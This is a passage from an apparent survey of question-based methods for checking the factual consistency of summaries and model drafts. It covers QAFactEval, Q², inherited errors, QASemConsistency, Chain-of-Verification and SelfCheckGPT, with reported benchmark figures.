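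QAFactEval first uses a model to judge, as a separate step, whether the article answers the question. If the model judges that it doesn't, the score is 0, whatever answer the answerer finds. This guards against accidental matches. Suppose a draft says that Ana Ruiz won a medal in Porto, but the source mentions Porto only as her birthplace and never mentions a medal. An answerer that has to give some answer to "Where did Ana Ruiz win a medal?" may well pick Porto, which matches the draft exactly. Removing this rule lowered QAFactEval's accuracy to 72.1 percent, and removing the filter as well lowered it to 67.4 percent.

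The rule also penalizes some correct summaries. One article reported that the band Twisted Sister would play two shows in honor of a member who had died, and the summary said "The band will perform two shows." The model labeled the question "Who will perform two shows?" unanswerable, so the pair scored 0. When Fabbri and colleagues forced the model to answer, it gave "Twisted Sister", and LERC scored the match 0.80.

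Scialom and colleagues tried to make such judgments more reliable by adding training examples that paired questions with unrelated passages. They did this because the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 were written to look answerable, while a question from a summary often has nothing to do with the text. On the XSum summaries, the added examples raised QuestEval's correlation with human judgments from 0.285 to 0.304.

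### Q² on chatbot replies

To test Q², Honovich and colleagues used conversations in which a chatbot is supposed to base its reply on a given sentence from Wikipedia. Three of the researchers labeled replies from two chatbots until they had 150 inconsistent and 150 consistent replies from each. They then labeled the other chatbot's reply in each of those conversations, bringing the total to 1,088. Their labels agreed closely on a sample of 100 replies (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

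Many of the errors were subtle. One reply said giant pandas were "reliant on vulnerable species", while the Wikipedia sentence called the panda a "conservation reliant vulnerable species". Almost all the important words match, but the answer to "What are they reliant on?" is "conservation" in the source and "vulnerable species" in the reply, and Q² gave the pair a score of 0.

Q² correctly classified 77.3 percent of the 600 test replies, half of which were inconsistent. Using token F1 instead of entailment to compare the answers lowered this to 73.1 percent. Running the entailment model once on the whole reply, with no questions, gave 65.3 percent. All three figures use an arbitrary cut-off of 0.5, so a better cut-off could change the gaps between them.

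Questions with no answer in the source did much to distinguish inconsistent replies from consistent ones. For one chatbot, the source had no answer to 55 percent of the questions from inconsistent replies, compared with 15 percent for consistent ones. For the other, the figures were 62 and 10 percent. Comparing answers by entailment mainly raised the scores of consistent replies. For one of the chatbots, their average score rose from 0.52 to 0.70, while that of inconsistent replies rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

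Honovich and colleagues also simulated chatbots with error rates from 5 to 25 percent and checked whether Q² ranked them in the right order. The average correlation was 0.98, and 0.97 with token F1, so the better comparison made almost no difference. Each ranking involved only five error rates, and averaging hundreds of replies hides most mistakes about individual replies. A harder test used 260 replies from another collection, which people had rated for how well they used the facts provided. Q² had a correlation of 0.47 with these ratings, compared with 0.41 when it used token F1.

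Chatbots make personal statements that can't be checked against a source, a problem that news summaries don't have. One chatbot wrote, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The second sentence agreed with the source, but Q² also generated the question "What is purple?" with the expected answer "my favorite color". Q² discards questions that contain "my" or have "I" as their subject, but that rule misses this question because "my" appears only in the answer.

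### Which parts matter most

Fabbri and colleagues built QAFactEval by trying several options for each step and keeping the best. They tested it on SummaC, a benchmark of six collections of summaries that people had judged, where the task is to decide whether a whole summary is consistent with its article. SummaC uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so that guessing scores 50 percent even when errors are rare. The table shows the effect of changing one part and keeping the rest fixed.

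| Change | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5 |
| Ask only about names and similar items, not all short noun phrases | 66.4 |
| Train the question generator on SQuAD | 74.3 |
| Use a smaller question generator, also trained on SQuAD | 67.0 |
| Use the weakest of the other answerers | 75.7 |
| Compare answers by exact match | 68.4 |
| Compare answers by token F1 | 71.7 |
| Compare answers with the original LERC | 71.8 |
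| Skip the comparison and use only answerability | 73.3 |

Small differences between these figures could be due to chance, because Fabbri and colleagues measured them on a fifth of the validation data. For one of the six collections, that is about 170 summaries, of which only about 16 are inconsistent.

Question generation made a large difference. The best generator had learned to turn statements into questions, as FEQA's had, and stayed close to the wording of the summary. Its questions averaged 17 tokens, while those from the other generators averaged about 10. Some were clumsy, such as "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", but the extra detail in that question helped the answerer reply correctly with "Townsend's call-up". When a more fluent generator produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", the answerer replied "he shouldn't have been in the squad",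 which LERC scored at 0.30.

Changing the answerer made little difference, which seems to conflict with the QAGS audit, where misreadings of the article were the main problem. But Fabbri and colleagues used the same model throughout to judge which questions were answerable, which is an important part of the answerer's task. They varied only the answers to the questions that passed this check. They identify question generation and answerability as the key areas for improvement.

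The original LERC did no better than token F1 here either, which helps explain why Deutsch and Roth saw so little benefit from it. The gain came from retraining LERC on top of a model about three times as large, which raised accuracy to 77.3 percent. Using answerability alone also beat token F1, so comparing answers by word overlap was apparently worse than not comparing them.

On SummaC's test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for QuestEval, the best earlier question-based method. Fabbri and colleagues describe this 9.6-point gain as a 14 percent improvement, which is the gain relative to QuestEval's score.

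### Comparing the claim with the source directly

An entailment model can also check a claim without questions, by judging whether the source implies it. This removes the need to select spans, discard questions and compare pairs of short answers. It can also catch errors that questions about noun phrases don't target, such as a wrong verb. In the summaries that Kamoi and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the incorrect words were outside names and noun phrases.

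Many entailment models were trained on pairs of short texts, so long sources are harder for them. A common solution is to split the source into sentences, compare each summary sentence with each of them and keep the highest score. This can miss a claim whose support is spread over several sentences. The verdict also covers the whole summary sentence, so it doesn't show which part is wrong. In an example from Fabbri and colleagues, an article says that the Knicks beat the Rockets, and the summary says that they beat the Bucks. The entailment model reports only a contradiction, while answering the question "Who did the Knicks beat?" shows that the opponent is wrong.

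On SummaC, the best entailment method scored 75.7 percent, about 2 points below the question-based QAFactEval. QAFactEval did better on three of the six collections, and entailment methods did better on the other three.

*TRUE* tested the rebuilt Q², a single large entailment model and a smaller entailment method that works sentence by sentence. The 11 test collections included summaries, chatbot replies, paraphrases and claims checked against Wikipedia. The paper measured AUROC, which is multiplied by 100 here. The average leaves out two collections that overlapped with the smaller method's training data.

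| Collection | Q² | Large entailment model | Sentence-by-sentence entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine collections | 80.7 | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| QAGS summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | 83.5 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| QAGS summaries, XSum | 70.9 | 83.8 | 78.1 |
| Chatbot replies from Honovich and colleagues | 80.9 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| DialFact, another set of chatbot replies | 86.1 | 77.7 | 84.1 |

The averages are nearly equal. The best method that used neither questions nor entailment, a model trained to flag invented words, averaged 79.4. QuestEval averaged 71.4, so using questions doesn't guarantee a good result. Q² did best on dialogue, where small talk can confuse a model that judges the whole reply. The large entailment model did much better on XSum's short, heavily reworded summaries. The entailment model was also simpler to run, because Q² needed three models of the same size, one each to write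 questions, answer them and compare the answers.

Averaging the scores from all three methods raised the AUROC to 86.0, which is 4.5 points above the best single method. Averaging only the two entailment methods gave 83.8, and averaging Q² with either of them gave 84.7 or 84.9. Adding Q²'s questions to an entailment method therefore helped only about a point more than adding a second entailment method.

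Fabbri and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained a small network to combine QAFactEval with an entailment method. Accuracy rose to 79.5 percent after they tuned the network on human-labeled summaries, and this combined version was the one that beat earlier work by a statistically significant margin.

*TRUE* examined 80 cases that all three methods had misclassified and judged that the human label was wrong in 35 of them. Others contained one small error among many correct details. For example, an article said that French police had questioned the politician François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work, but the summary said the claims were that she had worked illegally. Most questions from Q² concerned the correct details, so the average score stayed high. Using the lowest score instead would catch such errors, but a single bad question could then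 fail a correct summary.

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer entailment. They argue that the long questions that work best already contain almost the whole sentence. Checking whether the source gives the expected answer to such a question is close to checking whether the source implies the sentence, but adds steps that can go wrong. Min and colleagues found in 2023 that asking a model directly about a fact worked better than generating a question, which is consistent with this conclusion.

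Direct checking has since gained the main advantage of questions, which is that they isolate one detail. An approach published in 2026 breaks a text into small question-answer pairs, each covering a single relation, such as who founded something or when. A person or a model judges whether a trusted text supports each pair, so nobody has to answer the questions separately and compare answers. An unsupported pair identifies the faulty detail. Crowd workers who marked errors this way reached substantial agreement about where the errors were.

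## From 2022: Questions that repeat an error or say too little

Suppose the sentence "Ana Ruiz founded the Lisbon clinic in 1931" has the wrong year. The source confirms the founder and the clinic but gives the year as 1934. A program that has seen only the sentence might write any of these questions:

| Question | Expected answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who founded the Lisbon clinic in 1931? | Ana Ruiz | Repeats the false year |
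| When was it founded? | 1931 | Doesn't identify the clinic |
| Did Ana Ruiz found it in 1931? | Yes | States the answer |
| When did Ana Ruiz found the Lisbon clinic? | 1931 | Works only if the founder and clinic are right |

The question about the founder contains an inherited error, a false detail that the program copied from the draft as if it were true. A careful answerer finds no clinic founded in 1931 and replies that the question has no answer. The program then marks "Ana Ruiz" as an error, although the name is correct. "When was it founded?" is under-specified, and the yes/no question leaks the answer. The last question works here, but if the draft had the wrong founder, the question would repeat the wrong name.

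A question needs enough detail to pick out one answer, and the program takes that detail from the sentence it is checking. A detail may be false or give the answer away, but leaving it out may make the question ambiguous. To choose well, the program would have to know which details are false, which is what the check is meant to find out.

### Finding the wrong words

Kamoi and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing whether question-based checks can find the wrong words in a summary. They used two datasets in which people had labeled every word as accurate or inaccurate. CLIFF contains two summarizers' summaries of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum articles, and GD21 contains one of those summarizers' summaries of XSum articles. The test sets had 150 CLIFF summaries from each news collection but only 46 from GD21.

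They used the scores that QuestEval and QAFactEval gave each name or noun phrase to judge whether that phrase was correct. They compared these judgments with those of DAE, an entailment model that judges one grammatical link between words at a time, and of a very simple baseline, exact word matching. The baseline marks a noun, name, number, adjective or pronoun in a summary as wrong if it appears nowhere in the article.

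Exact word matching located errors better than either question-based method on all three test sets. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, only for the phrases that both question-based methods evaluated. QAFactEval skipped about 30 percent of the phrases, and QuestEval skipped under 5 percent.

| Method | GD21 | CLIFF, CNN/Daily Mail | CLIFF, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word matching | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
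| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Exact matching is crude because it can catch only words from outside the article. It would miss the error in the summary with the wrong death date for the world's oldest person. But summarizers often add outside words to XSum summaries.

On GD21, the question-based methods beat both baselines at judging whole summaries, even though they were worse at locating errors. Inherited errors help explain the difference, since they can occur only when the summary already contains a mistake. In the clinic example, the questions about the founder and the year both fail, so the sentence gets a low score. It deserves that score, but Ana Ruiz is wrongly included among the failed details.

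### How often questions repeat errors

Kamoi and colleagues counted a question as inheriting an error if it contained a word that people had labeled inaccurate. They separated outside errors, which are details not in the article, from mix-ups, which combine the article's own details wrongly. The table covers questions written from CLIFF summaries that contain an error.

| Method and news collection | Repeats an outside error | Repeats only a mix-up |
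|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, CNN/Daily Mail | 9.1% | 17.3% |
| QuestEval, XSum | 44.8% | 3.6% |
| QAFactEval, CNN/Daily Mail | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| QAFactEval, XSum | 93.1% | 6.0% |

On XSum, almost every question QAFactEval generated from an inaccurate summary repeated an error. Its questions there averaged 21 tokens, compared with 14 for QuestEval's, so they repeated more of the summary.

To measure the harm, the researchers looked only at phrases that were correct and counted how many each method passed.

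| Method and dataset | Question repeats an outside error | Question repeats only a mix-up | Question repeats no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, GD21 | 3.1% | 9.3% | 15.5% |
| QuestEval, CLIFF CNN/Daily Mail | 93.9% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| QuestEval, CLIFF XSum | 30.5% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| QAFactEval, GD21 | 7.7% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| QAFactEval, CLIFF CNN/Daily Mail | 65.4% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| QAFactEval, CLIFF XSum | 63.8% | 40.0% | 65.4% |

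Correct phrases passed less often when the question repeated an error, though for QAFactEval on CLIFF's XSum summaries the drop was only 1.6 points. Repeated errors can't be the whole problem, because QuestEval rejected 44 percent of correct phrases on the same summaries, and about 85 percent on GD21, even when the question repeated no error. Part of the reason may be the cut-offs, which the researchers chose to give the best F1 on separate validation data.

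The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the questions that repeat no error include all those written from fully accurate summaries, which may be easier to check for other reasons.

### Questions written by people

Shorter questions repeat fewer errors, but they may leave out needed detail. In one example from Kamoi and colleagues, a summary correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has only one possible answer in the summary, so it passes the round-trip filter. But the article reports rain in several places, so an answerer may reasonably reply "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", and the program would then reject Cambridgeshire.

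To test whether better questions would solve the problem, the researchers wrote 2,186 questions for 150 CLIFF summaries and used them in QAFactEval in place of its own. For each phrase, they wrote the shortest question that a person could answer unambiguously from the summary, the longest reasonable one and, where possible, some in between. One summary reported that plans for a new hospital in Somerset had received £3 million from the government. The shortest question about the hospital was "What does the plan propose to build?" The longest also mentioned the government and the money.

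The longer questions inherited more errors, as expected. But the short, medium and long questions all located errors about as well as QAFactEval's automatic questions. Results improved significantly only when the researchers used the correct labels to pick the most favorable question for each phrase. They concluded that most phrases have a question of the right length, but that a program has no way to identify it. The improvement probably overstates how much the right length would help, because picking the most favorable of several scores improves results even if the scores differ only by chance.

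### What ambiguity costs

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) asked five models to answer fully specified and under-specified versions of factual questions from memory. On the under-specified versions, the share of correct answers fell from 59.9 to 31.8 percent. The share of wrong answers changed little, from 38.5 to 34.5 percent, because the models declined to answer or asked for clarification about a third of the time. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, it was right on only the fully specified version 97 times and right on only the under-specified version 20 times.

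When the model asks for clarification, a checking program can tell that the question needs rewriting. It is more harmful for the model to answer a different question from the one intended, because the program can mistake that answer for evidence against the draft.

Automatically written questions often have this fault. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) audited two collections of questions about pictures and found that 59 percent of the questions in one and 47 percent in the other were ambiguous. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could be about height or diameter. The audit traced most of the ambiguity to templates and automatic conversion from databases, which had dropped important qualifiers.

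Adding the missing detail helps, at least when the program has the right answer. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to find under-specified questions in four well-known collections. It flagged 16 to 53 percent of the questions, but these figures are rough because its labels were right only 71 to 77 percent of the time on test questions. After another model rewrote the flagged questions, GPT-4o's average token F1 on Natural Questions, one of the collections, rose from 37.0 to 57.3 percent.

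The model that rewrote the questions was given the correct answers. The researchers checked that the rewritten questions shared few words with those answers, but an answer can influence a question without sharing words with it. For example, the expected answer to the question in the paper's title is Manchester City, which a model can use to work out which championship the question is about. A program checking a draft has only the draft's answer, which may be false. If it uses that answer to clarify the question, it may choose the one interpretation that makes the draft look right.

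### Would stronger models help?

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that stronger models alone could not fix these problems. A perfect answerer would refuse to say who founded the Lisbon clinic in 1931, and the program would still reject Ana Ruiz. That argument holds for any program that treats "no answer" as evidence against the phrase it is testing. But an answerer could reply, "Ana Ruiz founded it, but in 1934." That reply confirms the founder and corrects the year, so a program that could interpret it would not reject Ana Ruiz.

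Models don't yet give such replies reliably. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests that ranged from neutral questions to demands for an article supporting the claim. Models that reason in writing before they answer failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims, and the same models did somewhat worse without the reasoning step. The failure rate may be lower for fact-checking questions, because they don't press the model to agree. The tests date from December 2025, and newer models may do better.

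Telling a model to look for false assumptions creates the opposite problem, in which it rejects true ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) asked models whether individual assumptions taken from questions were true. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93.7 percent of false assumptions about people and things listed in Wikidata, an online database, but accepted only 76.3 percent of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96 percent of false assumptions and accepted only 31 percent of true ones.

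How much these mistakes matter depends on how many assumptions are false. At the Wikidata rates, if 10 of 100 assumptions are false, the model will reject about 31 of the 100, and only 9 of those rejections will be right. If 50 are false, about 80 percent of its rejections will be right. The researchers estimate that 13 percent of the questions people ask chatbots contain a false assumption, and at that rate simply answering the question gave the best overall results. Questions written from a faulty draft can contain false assumptions far more often, as QAFactEval's questions did on XSum.

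A better question writer might also help if it could read the source. Kamoi and colleagues assumed that the program writes its questions from the summary alone, so it can't know which details are false. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, trained a model that reads both the claim and the evidence before writing any questions. During training, another model scores each question on three points:

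- whether the evidence answers it
- whether it covers a single point
- whether the answer given is faithful to the evidence

The reward multiplies these scores, so it is zero for a question that fails completely on one point. A question that repeats a false year should score badly, because the evidence doesn't answer it. A separate reward depends on whether removing the question would change the final verdict.

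The resulting model reached a balanced accuracy of 86.3 percent on familiar types of claims and 69.8 percent on unfamiliar ones. These figures measure verdicts on whole claims, so they don't show whether the model finds the wrong detail any better than QAFactEval does. The model also answers its own questions with the claim in its input, so its answers lack the independence that comes from hiding the draft.

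### Claims that stand alone

Checks that judge claims directly, without asking questions, face the same trade-off. When a program takes "She won a medal there" out of its paragraph, a reader can't tell who "she" is or where "there" was. Decontextualization means rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense on its own. *DnDScore* (2024) lists the usual edits, such as replacing pronouns with names, removing linking words and adding background information.

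Replacing the pronoun may not be enough. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim names only "Ann Jansson", a program may find support for it in a page about someone else with that name. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Also adding her birth date and club would make the claim harder to confirm, because many accurate pages about her leave those details out.

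They therefore require a rewritten claim to identify the people and events it is about while adding as little as possible. If several wordings identify the right person, they prefer the one that the most documents would support.

One experiment tested how often rewriting adds too much, using generated articles that supported a claim but left out one detail the rewriting might have added. A prompt that discouraged additions produced overloaded claims in 1.7 percent of cases, compared with 9.6 percent for a looser prompt. Even at these low rates, a biography with dozens of claims could contain an overloaded one.

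The researchers then tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a page about the right person. They also manually inspected 25 rewritten claims from each method.

| Version of the claim | Correct verdicts, all claims | Correct verdicts, unsupported claims | Still ambiguous | Adds too much |
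|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original short claim | 68.7% | 22.4% | not inspected | not inspected |
| Loose prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 28% | 56% |
| Restrictive prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 76% | 0% |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 74.7% | 38.8% | 24% | 24% |

Their method first asks a model whether it knows of several people with the name, then adds a distinguishing detail such as a profession. It gave the best balance in the small manual check. Even so, verdicts on unsupported claims were wrong more than 60 percent of the time. The distinguishing detail can also be wrong if the program takes it from a faulty draft.

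People sometimes disagree about whether a claim is clear enough to stand alone. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) recommends judging a rewritten claim by its effect on the fact-check instead. Missing detail does no harm if it doesn't change the evidence a system retrieves or the verdict the system reaches.

### Minimal question-answer pairs

A more thorough way to avoid inherited errors is to take almost all the surrounding detail out of the question. Cattan, Roit and colleagues, in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, do this with QASemConsistency, the method from 2026 mentioned at the end of the previous section. For the clinic sentence, it would produce pairs like these:

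- Who founded something? Ana Ruiz
- What did someone found? The Lisbon clinic
- When did someone found something? 1931

A trained model generates a question-answer pair for each person, thing, time, place or other detail attached to a verb, or to a noun that names an event, such as "death". A person or an entailment model then checks whether the source supports each pair.

The main example uses an article about a man who had measles when he died. Tests had not established the cause of death, but the summary described him as "a man who died of measles". Q² turned this into the question "Who died of measles?", with "a man" as the expected answer, and marked that answer wrong. QASemConsistency splits the claim into "Who died? A man", which the article supports, and "How someone died? from measles", which it does not.

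People found these pairs fairly easy to judge. Three trained crowd workers judged each of 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and search-engine replies, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.67 and 0.79. Agreement was only 0.35 among other annotators who had labeled individual words in CLIFF. The crowd workers had received detailed training and personal feedback, so the form of the pairs may not explain all of the improvement.

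For 27 percent of the verbs and event nouns, the source supported some pairs but not others, so a single verdict would have hidden the difference. The crowd workers also found unsupported pairs in 10 of 74 news summaries that the CLIFF annotators had marked as fully accurate. On review, the researchers agreed with the workers on seven, considered two debatable and thought the workers were wrong about one.

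Automatic judges were less reliable. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 75.7 percent on the news summaries, 82.4 on the biographies and 79.2 on the search-engine replies. The best of the specially trained entailment models scored between 70.4 and 78.0 percent. Rewriting the pairs as ordinary statements lowered one smaller language model's accuracy by 3 to 6 points. The researchers suggest that a word like "when" or "who" makes clear what the answer should be, though some of the loss may come from errors in the rewriting.

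QASemConsistency removes most inherited errors from the questions, but they can remain in the answers. In the measles example, one pair reads "Who was examined? A man who died of measles." The researchers list it as supported, although its answer repeats the false cause of death. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) similarly object to question-answer pairs in general because one answer can contain several facts.

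The short questions are also severely under-specified. The crowd workers could read the draft to learn who "someone" was, but the trained entailment models received only the source and the pair. Suppose that, according to the source, Ruiz founded the Lisbon clinic in 1931 and the Porto clinic in 1936, and a draft swaps the years. The source still supports the statement that someone founded something in 1936, so a judge given only the source and the pairs could pass every pair.

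Peisakhovsky and colleagues avoid the pairs by asking a model to compare the summary with the source and describe each error in its own words. The best of four models released in 2024 reached an F1 of 0.67. The models most often missed details that were true but absent from the source. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, the check caught 88.1 percent of the false ones. The models had apparently relied on memory rather than the source, and a model answering questions from a source could do the same.

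*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps a claim's context together but scores its parts separately. The method would store "Ana Ruiz founded the Lisbon clinic" as a core fact and attach "1931" as a qualifier. A model reads the whole fact alongside the source and marks any part that is wrong. If only the year is wrong, the claim gets half credit. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.090 for checking each full claim as a unit. This comparison used one overall score per biography, so it doesn't measure how often the method correctly identifies which detail is wrong.

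All of these alternatives require a source text. A model that checks its draft from memory can't answer "When did someone found something?", so its questions still need enough detail from the draft to identify the event.

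## 2023: A model answers questions about its own draft

In 2023, researchers began checking a model's drafts by asking the same model questions about the claims in them. If a draft says that Ana Ruiz founded the Lisbon clinic in 1931, a program asks the model when she founded it, and the model answers from memory.

A model that can see the draft may copy the year from it. The answer then leaks through the context rather than through the question. Careful prompting can prevent the copying, but it can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

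### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced Chain-of-Verification, which uses one model for every step. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the draft's facts, answers those questions, and revises the draft based on the answers.

In the paper's opening example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked where each was born, the model correctly answers Chicago and Boston. It had the information needed to reject both names but did not use it when writing the list.

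The four versions of the method differ in what the model sees while it answers.

| Version | What the model sees when answering |
|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its earlier answers |
| Two-step | The questions and its earlier answers |
| Factored | One question at a time |
| Factor+revise | One question at a time, followed by a separate comparison with the draft |

In the joint version, the model can see "1931" in the draft when it answers the question about the clinic's opening date. The two-step version removes the draft, but an early answer can still influence a later one. The factored version also prevents this by sending each question in its own prompt. Factor+revise adds a step in which the model compares a fact from the draft with the new question and answer, and labels the fact consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent. The model has to see the draft for this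 step, but it has already answered the questions.

Even the factored version doesn't fully isolate the answers from the draft. The model reads the draft to write the questions, so a question such as "What did Ana Ruiz found in 1931?" includes a year taken from the draft. The model also reads the draft again in the final step, when it writes the revision. The prompt for that step introduces the new answers with "From another source", although they come from the same model.

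### Results for Llama 65B

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones, so their figures are now mainly useful for comparing versions of the method with each other. They scored biographies with an automatic form of FActScore, the percentage of a biography's facts that Wikipedia supports.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
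|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The last two columns come from multiplying the score by the number of facts. They are approximate because the score is an average over biographies of different lengths.

No version increased the number of supported facts. The biographies became more accurate mainly because they lost a larger share of their unsupported facts than of their supported ones. If facts had been deleted at random, about 44 percent of those removed would have been unsupported, the same share as in the drafts. Unsupported facts made up about 60 percent of the net loss in the joint version and nearly 90 percent with factor+revise.

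Moving from the joint to the factored version, which hides the draft, raised the score by 2.9 points, and adding the explicit comparison step raised it by another 7.7. The paper doesn't test the comparison step with the draft in view, so it isn't clear how much of the 7.7-point gain depended on hiding the draft.

Hiding the draft made a bigger difference in a test with 56 requests for lists, such as politicians born in Boston. Precision, the share of listed names that were right, rose from 0.17 in the drafts to 0.29 with the joint version, 0.32 with the factored version and 0.36 with the two-step version. On harder lists taken from Wikipedia categories, it rose from 0.12 in the drafts to 0.15 with the joint version, 0.22 with the factored version and 0.21 with the two-step version. Answering the questions separately had no consistent benefit once the draft was hidden.

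The two-step version reduced the number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. The paper calls the drop in right names relatively small, but it is more than a third of them.

In a third test, on 418 questions that each had several short answers, the method also added correct answers. The factored version raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave, from 0.38 to 0.46. The joint version had the same precision and a recall of 0.42.

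The paper also reports that Llama with factor+revise beat PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, by 71.4 to 61.6 on biographies. That lead may come from the automatic scoring. In the study by Min and colleagues, human annotators had given PerplexityAI 71.5, about ten points more than the automatic score. For ChatGPT, the human and automatic scores differed by less than half a point.

### Open questions and yes/no questions

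Even if a program hides the draft from the model, the wording of a question can reveal the draft's answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues show the effect of such wording with two pairs of questions to ChatGPT. It correctly gave July 29, 1957 as the birth date of Fumio Kishida, a former prime minister of Japan, but said yes when they asked whether he was born on July 27 of that year. It also correctly said that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Washington, but when they asked whether he was born in Boston, it agreed and, in the same reply, named the Washington hospital where he was born.

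These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often a model agrees with a false detail. The paper's only measurement comes from its 55 requests for Wikipedia category lists. With the factored version, open questions gave a precision of 0.22 and yes/no questions 0.19. With the joint version, the wording made no difference (both gave 0.15), which makes sense because the model could already see the draft's answer.

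The difference of 0.03 is weak evidence because it amounts to three or four names. The factored version's final lists had about two names each, or roughly 110 in total. A stronger reason to prefer open questions is that a model can't answer them just by agreeing. Their answers also give the program a possible correction, which a plain "no" doesn't.

### Comparing 17 percent with 70 percent

Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that the method works because models answer short, separate questions more accurately than they answer long requests. About 17 percent of the names in Llama's draft lists were right, but the model correctly answered about 70 percent of the questions about individual names.

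The two percentages measure different tasks. To list politicians born in Boston, a model has to recall people given a city, whereas saying where Michael Bloomberg was born requires recalling a city given a person. Many people who know Bloomberg's birthplace would struggle to name five politicians from Boston. The gap therefore doesn't show that a model answers the same question better when asked it separately. Testing that would require asking for the same detail both ways, such as a birth year within a biography and then on its own.

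Nor does 70 percent accuracy determine how well the check will work. Take 100 listed names, of which 17 are right, and assume that the model gets 70 percent of birthplaces right for both the right names and the wrong ones. It confirms about 12 of the 17 right names and exposes 58 of the 83 wrong ones. For the other 25 wrong names, it gives a wrong birthplace, and everything depends on which one:

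- If it always gives the city in the original request, all 25 names stay, and precision is 12 / (12 + 25), or 0.32.
- If it never gives that city, all 25 names go, and precision is 1.

The factored version's actual precision was 0.32. That match doesn't prove that the model repeated its mistakes, because the rewriting step may have kept names that the answers had ruled out, and a person born in the right city may have had the wrong profession. But the calculation shows that a wrong answer barely lowers precision unless it agrees with the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises the same concern about specialized subjects such as engineering, where a model relying only on its own memory may confirm a wrong answer.

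### A question about a different event

A question can also be clear and free of leaks but test the wrong thing. To explain the comparison step, Dhuliawala and colleagues use a draft that mentions "the 1845 U.S. annexation of Texas". The checking question is "When did Texas secede from Mexico?", and the model answers 1836. They write that the program should detect an inconsistency, but secession and annexation were separate events, so the two dates don't conflict.

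The two dates don't conflict. Texas declared independence from Mexico in 1836, and the United States annexed it in 1845. If the program replaced 1845 with 1836, it would put an error into a correct sentence, and if it deleted the statement, it would lose a true fact. The program needed the question "When did the United States annex Texas?"

The round-trip filter described earlier could catch this mistake. A model that read only the quoted phrase would find no date for the secession, so the program would discard the question. Chain-of-Verification has no such filter. It also doesn't mark answer spans, so it has no record of which words a question is meant to test. The QAGS and FEQA teams had audited their questions by hand, but Dhuliawala and colleagues report no audit, so the frequency of such mismatches is unknown.

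### SelfCheckGPT: answers from other drafts

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had the answerer read text written by the model being checked. Their program sends the original request to the model 20 more times, with some randomness in the choice of words. They expected details the model had learned in training to recur in the new passages and invented ones to vary.

They tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the new passages, one of which uses multiple-choice questions:

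1. A trained model reads the sentence and writes a question with its answer.
2. Another model adds three wrong options.
3. A reading model chooses an option based on the draft, then chooses again based on each of the 20 new passages.
4. The program counts how many of the new passages lead to the same choice as the draft.

This closely resembles QAGS, with other drafts in place of the news article. Multiple choice avoids having to compare "March 5, 1898" with "1898", because two choices are either the same or not. But the reading model has to choose an answer even when a passage doesn't mention the subject. So another model estimates the probability that each passage answers the question, and the program gives less weight to passages that probably don't.

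If m is the weighted number of matches and n the weighted number of mismatches, the score for a false sentence is:

4ⁿ / (4ᵐ + 4ⁿ)

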